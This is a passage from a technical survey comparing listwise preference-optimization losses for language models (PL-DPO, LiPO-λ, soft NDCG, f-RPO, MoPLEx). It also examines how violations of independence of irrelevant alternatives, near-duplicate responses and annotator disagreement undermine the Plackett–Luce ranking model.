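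List length mattered more than the choice between these two losses. On Reddit TL;DR, most methods improved when Liu and colleagues used more than two responses per prompt, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily as the lists grew. Removing either factor from its pair weights made it worse on both tasks. In this study, a weighted loss over pairs therefore made better use of long rankings than a likelihood for the whole order.

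Only one of their tests used rankings from people. The training data for that test came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and had about 2,600 prompts with three ranked responses each. LiPO-λ won 27.10% of comparisons, all-pairs DPO 25.48% and PL-DPO 23.54%. The validation set had 155 prompts, so the gap between all-pairs DPO and PL-DPO was equivalent to three prompts.

Liu and colleagues label their PL-DPO results "DPO_PL (PRO)" and state that PL-DPO and PRO are equivalent. Both methods use the same product of choice probabilities, but PRO computes its scores without a reference policy, and its full loss also includes a supervised term and temperatures. The results therefore test PL-DPO and don't show how PRO would have performed.

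### Training on a search metric

*Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2025) optimizes normalized DCG (NDCG) itself rather than using DCG to weight pairs. NDCG divides DCG by its highest possible value for the list. Computing it requires sorting the responses by score, and a small change in scores usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero. The paper replaces the sort with a soft version, a matrix of probabilities that each response occupies each position.

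*Ordinal Preference Optimization* (2024), which presented the first version of the method, compared it with other losses on lists of eight responses scored by a reward model. The table shows win rates against the model before preference training. One judge is a preference model, and the other is GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

| Loss | Qwen2-0.5B, preference model | Qwen2-0.5B, AlpacaEval | Mistral-7B, preference model | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval |
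|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 60.75% | 57.95% | 71.90% | 74.75% |
| DPO, best against each other response | 60.32% | 58.74% | 84.43% | 86.69% |
| DPO, all pairs | 63.82% | 57.23% | 85.34% | 82.79% |
| PL-DPO | 63.03% | 57.05% | 83.79% | 83.46% |
| LiPO-λ weights | 62.30% | 58.72% | 85.11% | 86.13% |
| Soft NDCG | 64.25% | 61.64% | 84.98% | 87.54% |

PL-DPO is again close to all-pairs DPO, behind in three columns and ahead in one. Soft NDCG beats all-pairs DPO by more than four points on AlpacaEval for both models, but the two are level when the preference model is the judge. Approximating true NDCG more closely made the policy worse, so optimizing the right quantity does not fully explain soft NDCG's success.

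The largest difference in the table comes from which pairs are used. Mistral-7B scored 8 to 13 points lower on AlpacaEval when training kept only the best and worst responses than it did with any of the other losses.

### Allowing for wrong rankings

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the Plackett–Luce likelihood but allow for errors in the ranking. Their loss mixes two PL-DPO losses:

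robust loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on the recorded ranking + ρ × loss on the worst possible ranking

The worst ranking provably lists the responses from the lowest current score to the highest, so finding it takes one sort instead of a search through all K! orders. With weights 4, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the recorded ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.97, and the worst ranking C, B, A has a loss of 3.04. With ρ = 0.05, the combined loss is 0.95 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 3.04 = 1.07. The worst-case term grows as the scores spread out, so it discourages the policy from becoming too confident in any order.

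Wu and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt, and corrupted some rankings by moving a lower-ranked response to first place. They measured agreement with clean held-out rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 on average for random ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Corrupted training rankings | Model | Pairwise DPO | PL-DPO | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
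|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| 40% | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.251 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| All | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.036 | 0.119 | 0.154 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

For the larger model, PL-DPO outperforms pairwise DPO in every row. But Wu and colleagues describe the pairwise baseline only as using "chosen–rejected comparisons," which may mean one pair per prompt instead of all six. If so, PL-DPO had more information, and it is unsurprising that it holds up when every first place is wrong, since the later places are still mostly in the correct order.

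Small differences in the table also deserve little weight, because Wu and colleagues report τ for the 0.6B model on clean data with ρ = 0.10 as 0.284 in one place and 0.261 in another.

In a second experiment, the policy generated its own responses during training and a reward model ranked them. GPT-4 then compared the 8B model's responses with the dataset's preferred responses. Without the robust term, the model's win rate fell from 25.0% to 23.8% when the list grew from two responses to four. Adding the term with ρ = 0.05 raised the win rates to 27.7% for two responses and 28.9% for four, so the longer list added little even with the term.

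### Replacing the Plackett–Luce likelihood

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, replace Plackett–Luce's sequence of choices with a method called f-RPO, which trains the policy to separate a distribution that favors high-ranked responses from one that favors low-ranked responses. The loss depends on which f-divergence is used to measure the distance between the two distributions. With the total-variation distance and five responses, the paper's weighting amounts to maximizing the sum of σ(implicit reward) over the list, with coefficients 0.40, 0.26, 0.07, −0.19 and −0.54 from best to worst. The logistic function σ levels off at both ends, so a response whose implicit reward is already far from zero contributes almost no gradient.

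Their study contains the most direct result in favor of PL-DPO. They trained three base models with PL-DPO and with pairwise DPO for the same number of optimization steps, using lists of five responses that a reward model had ranked. They then measured Spearman's correlation between that ranking and the order of the trained policy's per-token log-likelihoods. PL-DPO scored 0.113 against pairwise DPO's 0.100 on the first model, 0.047 against 0.042 on the second, and 0.453 against 0.448 on the third. The first and third differences are several times their standard errors over five runs.

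However, training both methods for the same number of steps may not give them the same amount of data. Five responses make ten pairs, so if each pair counts as one training example, pairwise DPO gets through a tenth as many rankings as PL-DPO. Haldar and colleagues also kept only lists in which the reward model clearly separated neighboring responses, which removes the near-ties where a forced order would harm PL-DPO most.

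On the same three models, the total-variation loss reached 0.149, 0.129 and 0.486, a much larger gain over pairwise DPO than PL-DPO's. GPT-4.1 mini also judged the quality of each trained policy's text against that of its untrained base model on AlpacaEval. This comparison included ranked-choice optimization (RCPO), which Tang and Feng introduced in 2026. RCPO keeps DPO's implicit reward but allows other ranking models in place of Plackett–Luce. The version tested uses a Mallows-type model, in which rankings further from a central order are less probable.

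| Loss | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B | Gemma 2B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PL-DPO | 56.50% | 48.57% | 51.30% | 68.91% |
| RCPO, Mallows | 58.80% | 50.80% | 61.73% | 83.16% |
| f-RPO, total variation | 81.24% | 55.27% | 65.84% | 94.84% |

PL-DPO comes last on all four models, and on Llama 8B the judge found it no better than the base model. Haldar and colleagues did not include all-pairs DPO in this comparison, so the win rates don't show whether training with RCPO or f-RPO produces better responses than training with all-pairs DPO.

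## Choice studies: when people's preferences break the model

Most of the rankings in the training experiments came from reward models, which apply the same standard every time. Human rankings are a harder test for the Plackett–Luce model because its likelihood relies on IIA, and economists and psychologists have been finding choices that violate IIA since 1960.

### Near copies

The economist Gérard Debreu gave an early counterexample in his 1960 review of Luce's book. A listener picks a Debussy recording over a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time, whichever of two conductors leads the Beethoven, and has no preference between the conductors. Under Luce's axiom, the Debussy recording then has weight 3 and each Beethoven recording has weight 2. When all three are available, the listener would therefore pick Debussy with probability 3/7 and Beethoven with probability 4/7, so adding a second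 recording of the same symphony would make Beethoven the more likely choice.

Economists later retold the example with buses. A commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and then the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in color. One would expect the car to keep its 50% and the buses to get 25% each, but the model gives each option a third because it keeps the odds of car to red bus at 1 to 1.

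A developer who samples several responses from one language model can easily get near copies. Suppose an annotator ranks A, B and B′, where B′ is B with a few words changed. The annotator is equally likely to prefer A or B and always puts B and B′ next to each other, in random order. The four possible rankings, two with A first and two with A last, each have probability 1/4.

Splitting each ranking into all its pairs gives all three responses the same reward, which matches the 50% win rate in every pair. The Plackett–Luce likelihood is highest when A has a weight of 0.78 and each copy has a weight of 1, so A would beat B only 44% of the time. A's weight is lower because ranking it last counts as two choices against it, while ranking it first counts as only one choice for it.

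The fitted order can also be wrong. A's fitted reward stays below that of the copies unless the annotator prefers A more than 55.6% of the time. In a list of eight where the other seven responses are near copies, the threshold is 66%. The split recovers A's true win rate in both cases, because adding a copy doesn't change the odds in any existing pair.

### Experiments on human choice

Amos Tversky tested the effect of similarity in *Elimination by Aspects* (1972). Eight participants chose repeatedly from pairs and triples of dot patterns, college applicants and gambles. Each triple had two similar options and one different one. Choices between dot patterns, a simple perceptual task, were consistent with Luce's rule that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. With applicants and gambles, adding a similar option reduced the share of choices going to the option it resembled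 by a larger proportion than the share going to the third option.

Tversky proposed that people pick one aspect at a time, with probability proportional to its importance, and discard every option that lacks it. Aspects that all the options share do not affect the choice. If no two options share an aspect, the theory reduces to Luce's rule.

A decoy can also have the opposite effect and help the option it resembles. In *Choice in Context* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Tversky offered 60 people a $110 Emerson microwave or a $180 Panasonic, each at 35% off, and 43% chose the Panasonic. Another 60 people could also choose a $200 Panasonic at 10% off. In this group, 60% chose the cheaper Panasonic and 27% the Emerson, so the odds of choosing that Panasonic over the Emerson rose from 0.75 to 2.2. If people rank options by noisy utilities, adding an option cannot raise another's share, even if the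 noise is correlated.

Decoys may be less of a problem for annotators than near copies. Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (2014) that the decoy effect appeared mainly when numbers described the options, and tended to vanish when people saw or tasted them. Most language-model responses are prose without numerical attributes.

Luce reviewed the evidence in *The Choice Axiom after Twenty Years* (1977). He accepted that the axiom holds only under delicate conditions, and thought its greatest strength might be as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", a simple standard on which economists and sociologists could build theories. This defense is less useful in reward learning, where the likelihood has to describe how annotators actually choose.

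### Tests on ranking datasets

One indirect test of IIA is whether a model that doesn't assume it predicts new rankings better. In *Learning Rich Rankings* (2023, first published in 2020), Seshadri, Ragain and Ugander let each item's appeal depend on which other items remain. Their contextual repeated selection (CRS) model still builds a ranking from the top down and includes Plackett–Luce as a special case. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of held-out rankings (lower is better).

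| Dataset | Plackett–Luce | CRS |
|---|---|---|
| Sushi preferences | 14.24 | 13.47 |
| Dublin North election | 8.36 | 7.59 |
| Dublin West election | 6.36 | 5.86 |
| Meath election | 8.46 | 7.56 |
| NASCAR races | 113.0 | 102.6 |
| Search results | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| PREF-SOC collection | 5.52 | 5.54 |

The gap on the sushi data means that CRS gives a typical held-out ranking about 2.2 times the probability that Plackett–Luce does. Guessing at random among the orders of ten kinds of sushi would score 15.10, and CRS improves on that score by almost twice as much as Plackett–Luce does. On PREF-SOC, CRS's extra flexibility brings no gain.

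In the elections, the two models predict the first choice about equally well, and CRS's advantage is largest for the places just below it. Seshadri and colleagues suggest that many voters rank the candidates of one party and then stop. Once a voter has picked one candidate, the others from the same party become more likely to be picked next, a change that fixed weights cannot represent.

These results show that IIA fails for the rankings taken together, but they don't show that any single voter violates it. None of the datasets contains language-model responses, so the size of the gains may not carry over to RLHF.

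### Annotators with different tastes

People who each obey IIA can violate it as a group. Suppose half of all commuters want only a car and half will take either a red bus or a blue bus. With all three available, the car gets 50% and each bus 25%, so the odds of car to red bus are 2 to 1. Without the blue bus, its riders take the red one and the odds become 1 to 1.

Full rankings from these commuters have the same distribution as the rankings of A, B and B′, with four equally likely orders. A developer therefore can't tell from the rankings alone whether two responses are near copies or the annotators have different tastes. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model by maximum likelihood underrates the car just as it underrates A.

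Pairwise comparisons can hide such differences completely. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider users whose rewards are weighted sums of a response's features. If half the users have one set of weights and the other half have the negatives of those weights, users split 50–50 on every pair, as they would if nobody had any preference.

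Choices among three responses can distinguish users with opposing preferences from indifferent users. For example, suppose the responses score −1, 0 and 1 on a single feature, with a coefficient of 2 for half the users and −2 for the rest. Users in both groups pick the middle response about 12% of the time, whereas indifferent users would pick it 33% of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics the general result that, with unlimited users, one choice per user from three or more responses determines the whole distribution of coefficients. The result requires linear rewards, enough variety in the responses, and no connection between a user's tastes and the responses that user sees. Pairwise comparisons can also determine this distribution if the developer knows who made each one and has many from each user, but the number needed grows with the number of coefficients. *Direct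 Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that, without annotator information, no estimator that minimizes an average loss can consistently recover how much users' reward differences vary.

In a simulation, Chidambaram and colleagues gave 30% of users one personality, 30% its exact opposite and 40% a third. Each user made one choice, and an algorithm sorted users into types while training a policy for each. Having users choose among three responses instead of two raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for the first type and from 55.0% to 58.4% for its opposite, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third. When the true types were known, accuracy was 71% to 77%. Some of the gain may come from having more data, since a choice among three equally good responses carries about a third more information than a choice between two.

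### Fitting several Plackett–Luce models at once

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a separate Plackett–Luce model to each hidden type. It starts from a stricter limit on what can be learned from rankings. With k types and rankings of m responses, some different mixtures are indistinguishable whenever m ≤ 2k − 1, so two types need rankings of at least four responses. For example, a population split equally between the orders A, B, C, D and B, A, D, C gives the same rankings of any three responses as one split equally between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D.

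This limit is compatible with the result that three responses are enough. Li and colleagues let each type have any weights on a fixed list. Chidambaram and colleagues instead assume that one set of coefficients determines a user's rewards on every prompt, so choices among many different responses all help estimate those coefficients.

MoPLEx lengthens short rankings by generating extra responses from the base model and placing them, unordered, below the ranked ones. It then alternates between estimating the probability that each ranking came from each type and refitting each type's model with those probabilities as weights. To save computation, it runs the full model on a few responses and estimates the other scores from gradients.

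Li and colleagues prove that longer lists can make the types identifiable, but their proof assumes that annotators choose their top m from the whole list. In practice, MoPLEx assumes that the generated responses rank last. A trained ranking model scored over 81% of them below the existing responses, which makes this assumption reasonable, but the longer lists still contain no new judgments from annotators.

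The main test used UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt. Four criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty, represented four types of annotator. MoPLEx assigned 70.9% of held-out rankings to the correct criterion, compared with 27.2% for the best mixture of Bradley–Terry models. On Persona, which has pairs labeled according to 12 demographic profiles, the figures were 57.1% and 19.6%.

| Version | Pairs ordered correctly |
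|---|---|
| Full MoPLEx | 75.0% |
| Rankings split into pairs | 71.6% |
| No generated responses | 70.7% |
| One type instead of four | 65.5% |

Allowing for several types adds 9.5 points, while using the Plackett–Luce likelihood instead of pairs adds 3.4. The 3.4-point gain is only slightly larger than the standard deviation across the three runs, which was nearly 3 points for each version.

A mixture can represent differences in taste, but it can't reproduce the microwave result, because adding an option never raises another option's share within any type. People can also disagree without belonging to different types. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) separates lasting differences between people from answers, such as ties, that people can't give when they must choose between two responses.

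### Responses that divide opinion

Nagpal (2025), in *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities*, shows that the Plackett–Luce likelihood has the same form as the partial likelihood of the Cox proportional-hazards model, a standard tool for analyzing survival times. The alarm clocks in the Gumbel account help explain why, since their rates can change over time without affecting the probability of any order, as long as the ratios between the rates stay fixed.

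A response that some annotators love and others hate breaks this condition, because its clock tends to ring either very early or very late. It gets more top ratings and more bottom ratings than a bland response. Nagpal argues that Plackett–Luce will probably misrepresent such preferences, but reports no experiments. The paper also applies this warning to Bradley–Terry. That goes too far, because Yellott showed that pairwise choices can follow Bradley–Terry under other noise distributions.

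### Near-certain preferences

A model can also be fragile when its assumptions hold. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time and A and C are evenly matched, so B beats C 1% of the time. If a second training run gives A a 98% chance of beating B and still gives B a 1% chance of beating C, the odds of A beating C become 49 to 99. A change of one percentage point in one learned comparison thus lowers A's chance of beating C from 50% to about 33%.

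Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) derived this sensitivity in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* and looked for it in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained the model with DPO on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. The first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. They varied how often the second beat the third, and included no comparisons between the first and third. Small changes in the data sometimes moved the learned preferences from near 0 to near 1, though not always where the formula predicted.

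They also prove that Plackett–Luce with three or more items is less sensitive than Bradley–Terry, which Katkuri and colleagues cite as an advantage of ranking. However, the proof compares the sensitivity of a whole ranking's probability with that of a pair's probability. For the same rewards, both models give A the same chance of beating C, so that chance is equally sensitive under both. Ranking A, B and C together helps because the data then include a direct comparison of A and C, but splitting the ranking into pairs also keeps that comparison.

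### Arrow's condition of the same name

Luce described his axiom as a probabilistic form of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the shared name still causes confusion. Luce's condition concerns the odds in one chooser's decisions, while Arrow's applies to a rule for combining many people's preferences and requires the group's choice between two options to depend only on how each person orders those two.

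*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard RLHF violates Arrow's condition. For example, if three of five people prefer blue to red, blue wins. Green is then added as a third option. The three people who prefer blue rank green last, and the other two rank it between red and blue. RLHF with Bradley–Terry rewards orders options by their total pairwise wins, which are now 7 for red, 6 for blue and 2 for green. Red now wins, although nobody has changed their preference between red and blue.

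The fitted Bradley–Terry model still satisfies Luce's condition, since its weights give the same odds of red to blue on any menu. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the five rankings doesn't put blue first either, as the weights are about 0.53 for red, 0.32 for blue and 0.15 for green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose choosing responses by a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average in majority votes. It picks blue here, needs only pairwise data, and does not penalize the other responses when one response has copies.

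### Whether a wrong model is good enough for training

Developers mainly need rewards that put better responses above worse ones, so a model with the wrong probabilities could still be useful. Plackett–Luce predicts first choices in the Irish elections about as well as CRS does. The robot policies that Katkuri and colleagues trained on Plackett–Luce rewards succeeded about as often as those trained on rewards from pairs. But a single vision-language model ranked the images, so the experiment did not test disagreement between people.

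The defense is weaker when lists contain near copies or annotators disagree. Fitting with the Plackett–Luce likelihood can then produce errors in the order itself. On UltraFeedback, ignoring annotator types lowered accuracy in ordering pairs by 9.5 points.

The defense also does not favor whole rankings over pairs, since the full likelihood is more precise only if Plackett–Luce is correct. Removing near copies before annotators rank a list would prevent one source of error under either loss, but annotators would still disagree with each other.
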